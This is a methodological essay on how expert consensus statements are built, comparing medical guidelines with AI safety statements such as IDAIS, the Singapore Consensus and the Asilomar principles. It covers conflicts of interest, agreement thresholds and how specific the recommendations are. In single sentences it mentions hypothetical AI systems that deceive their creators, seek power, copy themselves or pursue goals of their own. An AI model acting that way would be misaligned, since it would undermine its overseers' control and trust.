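A guideline on severe sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, shows what critics fear. Its main funder, the drug company Eli Lilly, was marketing its own sepsis drug, activated protein C, and many of the panelists had ties to the company. The Institute of Medicine reports that the company and the panel defended the recommendations as based on high-quality trials, while many other experts thought the panel had undervalued studies of standard treatments and neglected the drug's side effects. *How to recognize a trustworthy clinical practice guideline* (Lima, Mirza and Guyatt, 2023) reports that later evidence showed the drug increased bleeding and did not reduce deaths. But panels without financial ties also recommend treatments that later fail, so a single case can't show how much the money mattered.

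Nejstgaard, Bero and colleagues (2020) made the best attempt at a general answer in *Association between conflicts of interest and favourable recommendations in clinical guidelines*. They pooled four studies covering 86 guidelines and found that guidelines with financial conflicts made favourable recommendations 1.26 times as often as those without (relative risk 1.26, 95 percent confidence interval 0.93 to 1.69). If 50 of every 100 guidelines without conflicts recommended a drug, the estimate for guidelines with conflicts would be 63 of every 100, with an interval of about 47 to 85. The data are therefore consistent with a slight reduction, no effect or a very large increase.

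The main problem is that the two sets of guidelines may differ in other ways. More guidelines would narrow the interval but wouldn't solve this. Of the 21 studies in the whole review, 15 compared documents that covered different drugs, or the same drug in different patients. Guidelines should recommend more effective drugs more often, whoever writes them. Companies may also seek out doctors who already like their products, in which case the opinion came before the payment. The reviewers judged only one of the 21 studies to be methodologically adequate.

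Nejstgaard and colleagues also combined the guidelines with advisory committee reports, opinion pieces and literature reviews. The estimate was again 1.26, but this time the interval, 1.09 to 1.44, was entirely above 1, the value that means no effect. But they had not planned this analysis, and it too combines unlike documents. Votes by individual members of committees that advise on drugs and devices may be more informative, because members with and without ties can hear the same evidence at the same meeting. Across 17,816 votes, members with financial conflicts were 1.14 times as likely to vote in favour (1.07 to 1.21). That would turn 50 favourable votes in every 100 into 57, enough to decide a close vote.

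Hisatome, Hamada and colleagues (2023), in *Comparison of Recommendations Made by Committee Members*, compared the votes of panel members with and without relevant ties. A Japanese panel was deciding whether to recommend drugs that lower uric acid for patients with kidney disease, high blood pressure or heart failure. The 18 members without ties cast the real votes, and the eight with ties voted on the same questions as an experiment. All eight opposed the drugs for high blood pressure and heart failure, which made them slightly stricter than their colleagues. But, as Hisatome and colleagues acknowledge, the eight knew that their votes would not count and that researchers would analyse them, so they had good reason to look strict. The test would have been better if the members had not known whose votes counted.

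There is even less evidence on professional interests. In 12 guidelines on breast cancer, those with radiologists among the authors were about twice as likely to recommend routine screening, but the interval, 0.92 to 4.77, again includes no effect. Lima and colleagues conclude that the influence of conflicts on recommendations remains uncertain, but they still want readers to check for conflicts. Cochrane's *Conflicts of interest and recommendations in clinical guidelines*, a summary of the 2020 review, advises doctors to prefer documents by authors without financial conflicts. This seems reasonable because the possible harm to patients is serious and the figures don't rule it out.

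The Institute of Medicine's standards require panelists to declare their interests in writing before selection. People with conflicts should be a minority of the panel, the chair should have none, and funders should play no part in writing the guideline. Organisations don't always follow such rules. *Financial Relationships between Organizations That Produce Clinical Practice Guidelines* found that, of 41 organisations that said most of their panelists must be free of conflicts, 25 had published a guideline in which most panelists disclosed ties to companies. Conflicts also often go undisclosed. *Underreporting of conflicts of interest in clinical practice guidelines* examined 45 Danish guidelines and found conflicts among 53 percent of their 254 authors, but only one guideline included a statement about conflicts.

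### Who wrote the AI documents

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) bring together senior scientists, mainly from China and the West. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientists Andrew Yao and Stuart Russell, and Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu, convened the first meeting near Oxford in October 2023. Later meetings took place in Beijing, Venice and Shanghai. The Safe AI Forum, which supports the series, takes no money from corporate AI labs, but some signatories of the statements work for such labs. The chief executive of Zhipu AI and the head of research at ByteDance signed the Beijing statement in 2024, and a researcher at Anthropic signed the Venice statement that year.

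IDAIS publishes the signatories' names and job titles but does not identify who drafted the statements in its account of the meetings. The Venice statement was based on the scientists' discussions on the first day. Policymakers and other experts joined on the second day, including Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, who also signed the statement.

Singapore brought together more than 100 people from 11 countries in April 2025 for *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. A planning committee of eight, including Bengio, Russell and Zhang, produced the first draft. All eight were listed under universities or research institutes. The draft drew on research agendas including those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, so it contained the companies' ideas before their staff commented. Five writing coordinators managed the text, two of them from the Singapore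 government's Infocomm Media Development Authority.

The steering committee for *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* grew to 14 members and gained a link to industry through Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers. He had been an ordinary contributor in 2025. The three lead writers came from Harvard, Cambridge and Concordia AI, a Beijing-based group that works on AI safety. The secretariat consisted of staff from the Singapore authority, Concordia AI and the Future of Life Institute, an American group that campaigns on the dangers of AI.

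The companies' share of the contributors stayed at roughly a tenth, but the mix of companies changed. The 2025 list has 11 people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, and nobody from the big Chinese technology firms. The 2026 list has six people from the American companies, none of them from xAI, and four from Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance and Huawei. DeepSeek and Moonshot do not appear, although both are Chinese developers of powerful models that anyone can download, and the contributors made the safety of such models one of their priorities.

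Governments have a larger role in the other two bodies. They nominated the advisers to the International AI Safety Report, but Bengio, as chair, and a team of independent experts wrote it. According to the 2026 Singapore text, 29 national governments back the report. The United Nations has a more formal procedure for its scientific panel on AI, which the General Assembly created in August 2025. The Secretary-General proposes 40 members after an open call, and the Assembly appoints them to serve in a personal capacity. They must disclose conflicts of interest, and no more than two may share a nationality or an employer. The panel can therefore have at most two American and two Chinese members, although companies in those countries build most frontier AI. The rule prevents either country from dominating the panel, but leaves few places for people who have worked on the most capable systems.

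These groups overlap a great deal. Of the eight people who planned the 2025 Singapore text, six had signed at least one IDAIS statement. Bengio and Sören Mindermann, one of the Singapore text's lead writers, also worked on the International AI Safety Report. Agreement among the documents is therefore closer to many of the same people repeating their view than to separate groups of experts reaching it independently.

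Readers also learn less about contributors' interests from the lists of names than they would from a medical declaration. The Singapore lists give one employer or institution for most contributors, with a note that people speak for themselves, but omit shareholdings, consulting fees and research grants. Max Tegmark appears under the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2025 and under the Future of Life Institute, of which he is president, in 2026. IDAIS lists Tang Jie, who signed the Venice statement, as both chief scientist of Zhipu AI and a professor at Tsinghua University. Either post alone would mislead readers. Shareholdings matter more in AI than in most of medicine because an employee of a fast-growing developer may have most of her wealth tied to its value.

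Users are the group most clearly missing. The 2026 Singapore text sets research priorities on the mental health of people who talk to chatbots and on AI-generated images of child abuse, but it lists no contributor as affiliated with a hospital, a mental health service or a child-protection charity. Medical panels have tried to fill a similar gap by including patients, who can weigh risks differently from doctors. In one study that the Institute of Medicine cites, patients at high risk of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, cared more than doctors did about avoiding a stroke and less about avoiding bleeding. But including patients may achieve little. In an English guideline programme, individual patients rarely spoke, struggled with the technical language, and saw none of their suggestions acted on. A patient advocate who was used to talking with doctors did better.

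The AI groups are also far larger than medical ones, which usually have 10 to 20 members. Murphy and colleagues found that a panel's judgments become much less reliable below about six members and improve little above about 12. A hundred contributors can catch more errors and represent more countries, but they can't all write the document. Most comment on a draft, and commenters can change a sentence more easily than what the document is about. The choice of the eight people who prepared the first Singapore draft probably mattered more than the choice of any eight commenters.

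### Should the companies be in the room?

Some people want AI companies to help write consensus statements because they expect the companies to be more willing to follow them as a result. Others think the companies will weaken whatever they help write. Both could be true. In medicine, there is much better evidence on how panelists affect the text than on how they affect whether people follow it.

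The argument for including the companies has a close parallel in medicine. Lomas argued in 1993 that members of a key discipline will feel they own a guideline and support it only if their discipline contributes to it. An Institute of Medicine committee had made a similar case in 1990, adding that a broad panel is more likely to spot practical problems. These reasons are plausible, but they are not measurements of what doctors did. The Canadian caesarean trial showed that a respected colleague can change practice, but it varied who taught the guideline, not who wrote it. A proper test would have panels with different mixes of members write advice on the same question, then compare how widely similar hospitals adopt it.

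Even if companies more often followed the texts they helped to write, that would not show that their presence on a panel had improved safety. Suppose six companies each give outside testers two weeks with a new model. A panel without company members recommends eight weeks, and two companies comply. A panel with company members recommends three weeks, and all six comply. Uptake is 33 percent for the first panel and 100 percent for the second, but the first adds 12 weeks of testing in total and the second adds six.

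The problem is worse when the panel takes its recommendations from the companies' own practice. The 2026 Singapore text has a companion report on AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little human supervision. Its ten principles draw partly on what leading developers said they do, and include giving an agent no more access than it needs and making sure people can interrupt it. Such a report can still be useful to smaller firms that have no safety team, but a developer that contributed its existing methods has nothing to change.

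The best evidence from medicine that companies would weaken a text is the finding that people criticise criteria that apply to them. The pooled figures on financial conflicts point the same way but are too uncertain to add much. The effect could be larger in AI, because these studies concern doctors with ties to a company, whereas an employee depends on the company for their salary and career.

AI consensus statements can make demanding recommendations even when company employees take part. Executives of Zhipu AI and ByteDance signed the Beijing statement, which called for a ban on developing AI systems that can copy or improve themselves without human approval, seek power or deceive their creators. The 2026 Singapore text, whose contributors included company staff, says outside authorities should know when developers are internally using powerful models that cross regulatory thresholds.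 However, these are requests for government action or further research, and an employee may find them easier to support than a rule that would delay her company's next model.

The Singapore texts contain few direct demands on developers partly because the organisers limited them to technical research and left out research on AI policy. The 2025 planning committee had no members listed under an AI developer, so blaming the companies for this would require more evidence. The committee may have chosen a narrow scope so that Chinese and American researchers could agree, so that companies would attend, or because its members were mostly computer scientists. Successive drafts, with comments labelled with each commenter's employer, would show whether company staff had removed anything important.

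A panel that leaves the companies out altogether loses expertise. The Institute of Medicine accepts that the people who know most about a treatment often have conflicts of interest, and this is even more true of frontier AI, where much of the relevant knowledge is secret. The Institute prefers to consult such experts and let them review drafts, but generally not to make them members. The American heart associations allow up to half of a panel to have industry ties but bar those members from voting on recommendations that affect their interests. An AI panel could similarly ask company engineers what a test would cost and whether it would work, then leave the decision to others. That would require a vote, and the Singapore organisers describe only rounds of comments and revisions.

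## How agreement is defined and counted

Organisers have a lot of freedom to choose an agreement threshold and how to count votes towards it. The same ratings can produce a long list of agreed recommendations under one rule and a short list or none under another. Readers seldom notice, because organisers tend to call the result a consensus whichever rule they used.

### The usual rules in medicine

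*How Delphi studies in the health sciences find consensus* (Schifano and Niederberger, 2025) reviewed 287 health studies published between 2018 and early 2021. In 81 percent of them, consensus meant that a set percentage of the panel agreed. That threshold was usually 70 percent (87 studies), 80 percent (67) or 75 percent (49), with a median of 75 percent and a range of 40 to 100 percent. About 30 percent of the studies used a statistical measure such as the median rating or the spread of ratings, sometimes together with a percentage.

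The level of agreement reported depends on which answers the organisers count as agreement. If 40 percent of a panel choose 5 on a five-point scale and another 40 percent choose 4, agreement is 80 percent if both answers count and 40 percent if only the top one does. In the review, 129 studies counted two neighbouring points on the scale, 40 counted a single point, and in 35 it was unclear. The length of the scale also matters. Schifano and Niederberger describe an experiment by Lange and colleagues in which a 75 percent threshold produced the least consensus on a five-point scale and the most on a nine-point scale, though the researchers also counted different numbers of points as agreement.

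Researchers don't agree on what to call the result either. If 72 percent of a panel support a statement, that is high consensus under one scheme that Schifano and Niederberger mention, but only majority agreement under another. *Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 29 experts on European AI policy, set its levels at 80, 70 and 60 percent, which would make 72 percent medium consensus.

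An organiser who chooses the threshold after seeing the votes can decide how many statements pass. Only 36 percent of the health studies reported setting the threshold in advance. Eight studies set it afterwards, and 61 percent did not report when. Practice across the field may be worse, because Schifano and Niederberger left out studies with no clear definition of consensus. They read 490 papers in full and excluded 194, either for that reason or because it was unclear that the study was a Delphi.

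### What a cut-off does

The effect of a threshold depends on the size of the panel. If 70 percent of the experts in a field would agree with a statement, and an organiser picks panelists from the field at random, each panelist agrees with probability 0.7, independently of the others. With ten panelists, a 75 percent rule requires at least eight to agree. The chances of exactly eight, nine and ten agreeing are 23.3, 12.1 and 2.8 percent, so the panel has a 38 percent chance of reaching the threshold. With 100 panelists, at least 75 must agree, and the chance falls to about 16 percent.

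The same calculation for other panels and thresholds gives these chances that the statement passes:

| Panelists | 70% rule | 75% rule | 80% rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 65% | 38% | 38% |
| 20 | 61% | 42% | 24% |
| 100 | 55% | 16% | 2% |

On a panel of ten, the 75 and 80 percent rules both require eight votes. A panel of 20 can meet the 75 percent rule exactly, with 15 votes, so it passes the statement slightly more often under that rule than a panel of ten does.

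If a statement passes a panel's 75 percent rule when less than 75 percent of the field supports it, the panel has misrepresented the field. Larger panels are less likely to make this mistake, and less likely to reject a statement that has enough support. If 80 percent of the field would agree with a statement, it passes the 75 percent rule 68 percent of the time with a panel of ten and 91 percent of the time with a panel of 100. Half of the health studies that reported how many panelists took part in the last round had 26 or fewer, so chance probably determined whether many statements with support near the threshold passed.

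Real panelists are not independent of one another, which weakens the advantage of a large panel. If everybody copied one senior member, the statement would pass 70 percent of the time, whatever the panel's size or the threshold. Anonymous ratings prevent the crudest copying, but a Delphi study deliberately shows panelists the group's answers after the first round. Barrios and colleagues, whose experiment Schifano and Niederberger describe, found that panelists were more likely to move towards the group when told that agreement was above 75 percent than when told it was lower. When it was lower, some seemed to vote against the majority on purpose. A statement that starts just above the threshold may therefore finish well above it, partly because the organisers told panelists the level of agreement.

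Dropouts can also change the result. In the health studies whose panels did not grow, the last round had on average 19 percent fewer members than the first. Some researchers suspect that people with minority opinions are more likely to leave. Suppose 70 of 100 panelists agree with a statement, and it fails a 75 percent rule. If ten of the 30 who disagree skip the next round, the same 70 people make up 78 percent of the panel and the statement passes, although nobody has changed their mind. Organisers can reduce dropout by inviting everyone to every round, including those who missed one. In an experiment by Boel and colleagues, this produced a response rate of 61 percent, against 46 percent when organisers invited only people who had answered the previous round.

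A single percentage also does not show who disagreed. If 75 of 100 panelists belong to one profession, they can pass a statement under a 75 percent rule even if the other 25 reject it. Since profession affects ratings more than almost anything else about a panelist, an organiser with a mixed panel would do better to report agreement for each profession separately.

### High thresholds and thin text

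A high threshold for agreement gives organisers a reason to ask for less. Suppose that 95 percent of a panel support each clause of a recommendation, that objections to different clauses are unrelated, and that anyone who objects to a clause votes against the whole recommendation. A recommendation with two clauses then gets 0.95 × 0.95, or 90.25 percent of the vote, and one with three clauses gets about 86 percent. Under a 90 percent rule, adding the third clause makes the recommendation fail, even though 95 percent of the panel support that clause.

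An organiser who wants the text to pass will look for a clause to remove, often the one specifying who must act or by when, because it gives people something definite to object to.

The assumption that objections are unrelated is again a simplification, but the possible error is easy to work out. The three-clause version wins 95 percent if the same 5 percent of the panel object to every clause, and 85 percent if three separate groups of 5 percent each object to one. The 86 percent figure is therefore close to the worst case, and extra clauses will lose fewer votes on a panel where a few members dislike the whole project. Panelists also compromise, and may accept a clause they dislike to get one they want. But 95 percent is generous for a clause that would cost some of the voters money. Adding a third clause with only 80 percent support to the first two cuts support from 90 percent to 72.

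Organisers can avoid this penalty by holding a separate vote on each clause. All three clauses then pass with 95 percent, even though 14 percent of the panel reject at least one. The gap between support for each item and support for the whole document widens as the list grows. If 23 items each win 95 percent, and objections are again unrelated, only 31 percent of voters accept all 23.

### The vote at Asilomar

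The 23 Asilomar AI Principles came out of a conference in California in January 2017. The organisers wanted to find out whether researchers and companies had a shared vision for AI. According to the Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017), they first read reports on the opportunities and dangers of AI and compiled a long list of opinions on how people should manage it. They then looked for overlaps and simplified the list into a set of draft principles. Before the conference, they surveyed attendees for improvements and additions, and revised the draft heavily.

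At the conference, small breakout groups discussed the principles and wrote detailed comments. They proposed new principles and better wording for old ones, and in several cases produced competing versions of the same principle. The organisers then surveyed all the attendees on every version of every principle. The published list contains the 23 principles that at least 90 percent of the participants supported.

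This procedure was more careful than that of most AI statements. Attendees could shape the text before they voted, and they voted on each principle separately, which people who sign an open letter can't do. The threshold was also well above the 70 to 80 percent normal in health research.

But a vote between competing versions at such a high threshold favours wording that people can interpret in their own way. One principle reads, in full, "An arms race in lethal autonomous weapons should be avoided." It names no country or weapon system and doesn't specify what anyone would have to do to avoid the race. Another, called Capability Caution, notes that there is no consensus on how capable AI might become and advises against "strong assumptions regarding upper limits on future AI capabilities". Two people who signed the principles drew nearly opposite lessons from it. Dan Weld, a computer scientist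 at the University of Washington, agreed with it but was bothered by its apparent implication that superhuman AI might arrive very soon, an idea he considered a distraction from job losses and from terrorists using AI. Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville concluded that safety researchers should assume AI will become as capable as possible and prepare for it.

Under the principle on value alignment, designers should make sure that highly autonomous systems act in line with human values. Francesca Rossi, then at IBM, thought it should also cover systems that work closely with people, including those where a person makes the final decision. A broader version might have lost votes, as the calculation above would predict, or it might have passed easily. The Future of Life Institute's account omits the losing versions, so the comments of Weld, Yampolskiy and Rossi suggest, but can't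 show, that the vote removed stronger wording.

Length alone does not seem to lose votes. The research funding principle, which appears with the others in a California resolution on LegiScan, a database of legislation, is much longer than the one on weapons. It calls for funding research on how to keep AI beneficial and lists questions for researchers, such as how to build systems that do what people want without malfunctioning or getting hacked. Questions are easy to agree on because they commit nobody to an answer. A clause probably loses votes in proportion to what people would have to give up, but the simple calculation uses the same 95 percent for every clause.

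The Institute's account also omits the number of voters, the result for each principle, and when the organisers chose the 90 percent threshold. The individual results would be the most useful, because the published list doesn't distinguish principles with 100 percent support from those that only just reached 90. Governments or companies looking for a place to start would want to know the difference.

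### The 272-expert study of AI risks

The Delphi study *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest use in AI of the methods developed in medicine. In it, 272 experts from 37 countries judged how much harm each of 24 risks might cause by 2030, who was most vulnerable to it and who was responsible for dealing with it. The risks ranged from discrimination and fraud to AI systems that pursue goals of their own.

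Saeri and colleagues recruited participants by emailing people from their own database of authors and conference attendees, asking participants to nominate colleagues, posting a self-nomination form online, and approaching people through professional networks. They could track responses only for the first two methods, through which they invited 826 people and 163 (20 percent) completed the survey. About 110 more participants came through the other two. Every participant needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial pieces of research. Among those who gave details, 79 percent came from North America or Europe, and nine people worked for a frontier AI company. The team acknowledges that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried about it than other experts.

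The three rounds followed the usual Delphi sequence and ran in September, October and November 2025. After the first round, the organisers pre-filled each person's earlier answers to save time, which may have discouraged people from changing their minds. In an experiment on urban sustainability that Schifano and Niederberger cite, experts who saw their own previous answer changed it less often, though the final consensus was no different. Of the 272 experts, 214 (79 percent) completed all three rounds, a dropout rate similar to the average in health studies.

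The experts rated risks only in areas they claimed to know, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency in AI systems. This makes the individual ratings better informed, but no finding about the severity of a particular risk draws on all 272 experts. It also means that people who specialise in a danger judge how serious it is, so their expertise and their bias are hard to separate, as with the surgeons in the medical studies.

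#### A rule in three versions

The experts rated vulnerability and responsibility on scales from 1 to 5. The methods section defines consensus as at least 90 percent of ratings within one point of the median and more than 60 percent on the median itself. This is stricter than most medical consensus rules. However, a supplementary file gives the second threshold as 50 percent, and the captions of the supplementary charts include only the first condition.

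The version of the rule can change the result in close cases. Suppose 55 percent of raters choose 5, 40 percent choose 4 and 5 percent choose 3. The median is 5, and 95 percent of the ratings are within one point of it. The item reaches consensus under the rules in the captions and the supplementary file, but not under the rule in the methods section.

It could also affect Saeri and colleagues' conclusion that experts agree most about who is highly vulnerable. They report that the panel reached consensus on 81 percent of the items with a median of "extremely vulnerable", but on only 14 percent of those with a median of "moderately vulnerable". When the median is 5, the top of the scale, more than half of the ratings must be 5, so the item always meets the 50 percent condition. An item with a median of 3 may not. If 30 percent choose 2, 40 percent choose 3 and 30 percent choose 4, every rating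 is within one point of the median, but the item fails the 50 percent condition. The contrast may therefore be partly a result of the rule. If the team applied only the 90 percent condition, this explanation doesn't apply, and the contrast is probably real.

The experts agreed most clearly on who was responsible. For most risks, they placed responsibility mainly on the developers of general-purpose AI and on governments, regulators and standards bodies. They thought users and the public were the most vulnerable but had at most moderate responsibility. The study did not cover which remedies would work, so it does not give companies a particular measure to adopt.

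#### Eighteen risks out of 24

News coverage is most likely to focus on the experts' estimates of catastrophic risk. The experts judged that, without new efforts to reduce the danger, 18 of the 24 risks had a more than 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. Examples of a catastrophe were more than a million deaths, losses of more than 100 billion dollars, or the global collapse of democracy. They estimated that if companies and governments took practical, cost-effective measures, five risks would still be above 10 percent and all 24 would be above 5 percent.

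These figures are averages, calculated without the consensus rule. Each expert divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, and the team averaged the points across the panel. The team explains that the usual thresholds don't suit such answers, and that forcing each expert to pick one level would have hidden their uncertainty. Both reasons are good, but an average doesn't show how far the experts agreed. A mean of 12 percent could come from a panel in which everyone answers 12 percent, or from one in which a fifth of the experts answer 60 percent and the rest answer zero. In the second panel, four out of five experts would reject the claim that the risk is above 10 percent.

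The real panel was divided on exactly this point. Saeri and colleagues report that the experts differed sharply on how much probability to give to catastrophic outcomes. The five risks with the highest expected severity were these:

| Risk | Experts claiming knowledge of it | Mean probability of catastrophe | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% |
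| Competition between developers or states | 68 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% |
| Concentration of power | 80 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% |
| False information | 71 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% |

The intervals show how much the average might change with a different sample of similar experts, but not how far apart the experts were. The interval for false information includes values below 10 percent, so the count of 18 could easily have been a little lower or higher. Saeri and colleagues call the 10 percent line a convenient reference point and warn that small changes to the definitions of harm could move a risk across it. They had already made one such change after a trial with six experts, raising the financial threshold for a catastrophe from 10 billion dollars to 100 billion because some risks were already causing more than 10 billion dollars of damage a year.

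A better summary would give the share of experts who put each risk above 10 percent. If 80 percent of them put weapons and cyberattacks above that level, that would be a consensus by the normal standards of medicine. The team published its data, so anyone can calculate these shares.

One question did go to all 272 experts, who could each pick up to three risks that concerned them most. The most popular choice, weapons and cyberattacks, appeared on 26.8 percent of the lists. If everyone had picked three at random, each risk would have appeared on 12.5 percent. The experts' concerns overlap somewhat, but most experts did not pick even the most popular risk.

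### Agreement without a vote

The best-known recent statements on AI safety set no threshold for agreement. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* presents "points of broad consensus among diverse researchers", and the 2026 edition repeats the phrase. In both years the organisers revised the text in response to comments, but they describe no vote, threshold or procedure for recording dissent. Being listed as a contributor shows that a person took part, but not that they support every priority in the text.

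This method has an advantage over a vote because a clause can survive even if 15 percent of the contributors dislike it. The organisers of the first edition tried to include the terms and research topics that participants suggested, which tends to make a text longer. Researchers who disagree about what matters most can all find their subject in it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* covers topics as different as screening orders for synthetic DNA and checking whether an AI system that supervises another can be trusted. Its contributors may well agree that all of its topics deserve study, but a funder with money for three projects needs to know which ones the group would put first. A simple ranking exercise at the meeting could have shown this.

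*The Asilomar Principles for Governing AI Applications in Nuclear and Biological Security* (Berke, Herzog and colleagues, 2026) shows the same trade-off. It sets out seven principles that the secretariat of an April 2026 conference adopted "on the basis of deliberations" among more than 100 experts, and it describes no vote by the participants. The text is far more demanding than the 2017 Asilomar principles. The principle on nuclear weapons alone requires that AI never start or authorise their use, that people be able to overrule an AI system even under severe time pressure, that civilian and military authorities be able to audit any system that supports nuclear decisions, and that governments deploy new surveillance and command systems only if shown to reduce the risk of nuclear use.

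If each of those four demands had 95 percent support and objections were unrelated, 81 percent of the experts would accept the whole principle, which is not enough under the 2017 rule. This fits the idea that a high threshold leaves a text with fewer demands, though the two conferences also differed in subject, participants and date. The drawback of the stronger wording is that nobody outside the meeting can tell whether 95 or 55 percent of participants would have voted for it. Although the principles carry the secretariat's name, many readers will still hear "Asilomar" and assume that the process was the same as in 2017.

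Organisers can also publish the disagreement. Ojanen and colleagues used a policy Delphi, a variant designed to bring out the range of expert opinion and the reasons behind it. They invited 203 people and received 22 responses in the first round and 19 in the second. Only 12 people answered both. They did not ask the panel to revise its first answers. With 19 respondents, one person can move a result from medium to high consensus, since 15 votes make 79 percent and 16 make 84. The written reasons don't depend on these fragile percentages. A regulator who knows why a fifth of the experts oppose a rule can sometimes change the rule to meet the objection.

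### Thresholds and later practice

A stricter threshold might produce a statement that more people follow, but Schifano and Niederberger did not test this. The experiments they describe measured panelists' ratings, the level of agreement and the response rate, but not whether clinics used the recommendations. They reasonably warn that poor methods could harm the acceptance of results, but they did not measure this effect.

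Even a strong link between agreement and uptake would be hard to interpret. Panelists agree most readily on things that are cheap, familiar or already common. A recommendation with 95 percent support would then have high uptake but little influence, because most of the people it addressed already followed it. Agreement among those people also doesn't guarantee action. More than four in five of Ontario's obstetricians agreed with the statement on caesareans, but their practice barely changed.

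Researchers could estimate a consensus statement's influence separately from the prior popularity of its advice by comparing many recommendations that fell just above or below the agreement threshold. Under a 75 percent rule, a panel publishes a recommendation with 76 percent support and drops one with 74 percent. The two are about equally popular, so if clinicians later adopt the published one more often, its inclusion in the statement is a likely reason. Panels would have to record the votes on recommendations they rejected, and someone would have to measure how often clinicians adopted those too.

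Panels could also ask their members whether they expect a recommendation to be followed. Ojanen and colleagues had experts rate separately how desirable and how probable various developments were, and found that some of the most desirable, such as a greater role for citizens in AI policy, seemed less likely to happen. An AI safety panel could ask its members from companies whether their employer should run a certain test, and then whether it would do so within a year. Answers to the second question would show how much of the agreement was likely to lead to action, and somebody could check them a year later.

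## How specific the recommendations are

The specificity of a recommendation is how exactly it defines who should do what, when, and what would show that they did it. "Doctors should take care with antibiotics" is barely specific. An invented alternative, "family doctors should not prescribe antibiotics for an earache in its first three days unless the patient is under two", is much more specific, and a clinic could check its records to see whether its doctors complied. A high agreement threshold tends to remove such detail, so organisers need to know what they lose without it.

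### Clear and vague advice in Dutch clinics

Grol, Dalhuijsen and colleagues (1998), in *Attributes of clinical guidelines that influence use of guidelines in general practice*, compared 47 recommendations from ten Dutch national guidelines for family doctors, covering everyday problems such as acne, sprained ankles, ear infections and high blood pressure. For three months, 61 doctors filled in a form after each consultation to which one of the guidelines applied, recording 12,880 decisions. Four of the researchers separately judged which traits each recommendation had. The doctors followed the recommendations in 61 percent of decisions overall, but the rate varied a great deal with these traits.

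| Trait of the recommendation | Followed when it had the trait | Followed when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Vague and not specific | 36% | 67% |
| Controversial | 35% | 68% |
| Demanded a change in routine | 44% | 67% |
| Based on research evidence | 71% | 57% |

The link between clear wording and uptake may not be causal, because nobody chose at random which recommendations to word clearly. Panels may write vaguely when the evidence is thin or the members disagree, and doctors may ignore such advice however it is worded. Suppose doctors follow controversial advice in 35 percent of cases and other advice in 70 percent, and wording makes no difference. If three quarters of the vague recommendations are controversial but only a quarter of the clear ones are, doctors will follow the vague ones in 44 percent of cases and the clear ones in 61 percent.

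Grol and colleagues checked for this kind of overlap with a regression, which estimates each trait's contribution while holding the others constant. Controversy, vagueness and the need to change a routine were each linked to what the doctors did, largely independently of the other two. Together the three explained 17 percent of the variation, so causes that the researchers did not measure may account for much of the rest.

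The figure for vague advice is also less reliable than one would expect from 12,880 decisions, because wording varies by recommendation and the study had only 47 recommendations, with an average of 274 decisions each. At that average, the 2,280 decisions about vague advice would come from about eight recommendations, so one or two unusual ones could change the 36 percent figure a lot. The four judges agreed only moderately about which recommendations had which traits. It is also harder to tell whether a doctor has followed a vague instruction than a clear one. Grol's team warned that the results could not establish cause and called for trials that compare different kinds of recommendations.

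### Two trials of wording

Shekelle and colleagues published such a trial in 2000, with 545 American internists, neurologists and specialists in physical medicine. The guideline covered when to order electrical tests of the nerves and muscles for patients with low back pain. Gagliardi, Brouwers and colleagues (2011) report in *How can we improve guideline use?* that some doctors received the usual guideline, while others received a version with short case histories that showed how to apply it to different patients. The doctors then decided what to order for a set of imaginary patients. Oxman, Schünemann and Fretheim (2006) report in *Improving the use of research evidence in guideline development* that doctors with the specific version ordered significantly more tests for patients who needed them and significantly fewer for patients who did not. The added detail therefore did not simply make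 doctors order more tests for everyone.

The trial measured decisions on paper, and Ontario's obstetricians showed that doctors' answers can differ widely from their practice. Overstatement should affect both groups alike, so the direction of the result is probably right, but the effect in a real clinic could be much smaller. The imaginary patients also resembled the case histories in the specific guideline, so some doctors may simply have matched the patients to those cases.

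Oxman and colleagues found no comparison of wordings except Shekelle's, but Gagliardi and colleagues describe another trial. In it, wording a guideline in terms of specific behaviour improved patients' attitudes to the advice, their confidence that they could use it and their intention to do so. Neither this trial nor Shekelle's measured what doctors did with real patients, so the experimental evidence for specificity is encouraging but limited.

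RAND came close to filling this gap for consensus statements. In *Variations in the Content and Style of NIH Consensus Statements, 1979-1983*, Kahan, Kanouse and Winkler (1984) sorted 24 NIH statements by style. Discursive statements were long and abstract and made few recommendations. Didactic ones gave practical, detailed guidance, and scholarly ones concentrated on the state of the evidence. But Kaluzny noted some years later that nobody had systematically studied how such features affected doctors' decisions. RAND's own study of hospital records covered only four panels, too few to compare the three styles.

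Detail alone is not enough to change practice, though. The recommendations on two-step breast surgery and on hepatitis B vaccine for every infant were about as specific as advice can be, but they had little influence on doctors. The doctors evidently had reasons other than unclear wording for not following them.

### Evidence, habits and costs

In the Dutch study, doctors followed evidence-based recommendations 14 percentage points more often than other recommendations. The gaps for vagueness, controversy and disruption to routine were larger. Many doctors are still likely to ignore advice that they dislike or that disrupts their routine, even when excellent trials support it.

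Advice that fits existing routines gets high uptake without changing much, so a panel that chose its advice for high uptake would drift towards recommending existing practice. Suppose doctors follow an undemanding recommendation in 67 percent of cases, but would have done the same thing in 65 percent without it. They follow a demanding one in only 44 percent of cases, but would otherwise have done so in 20 percent. The demanding recommendation has changed the care of 24 patients in every 100, compared with 2 for the undemanding one. Grol and colleagues suspected that some of their recommendations described what doctors were already prepared to do.

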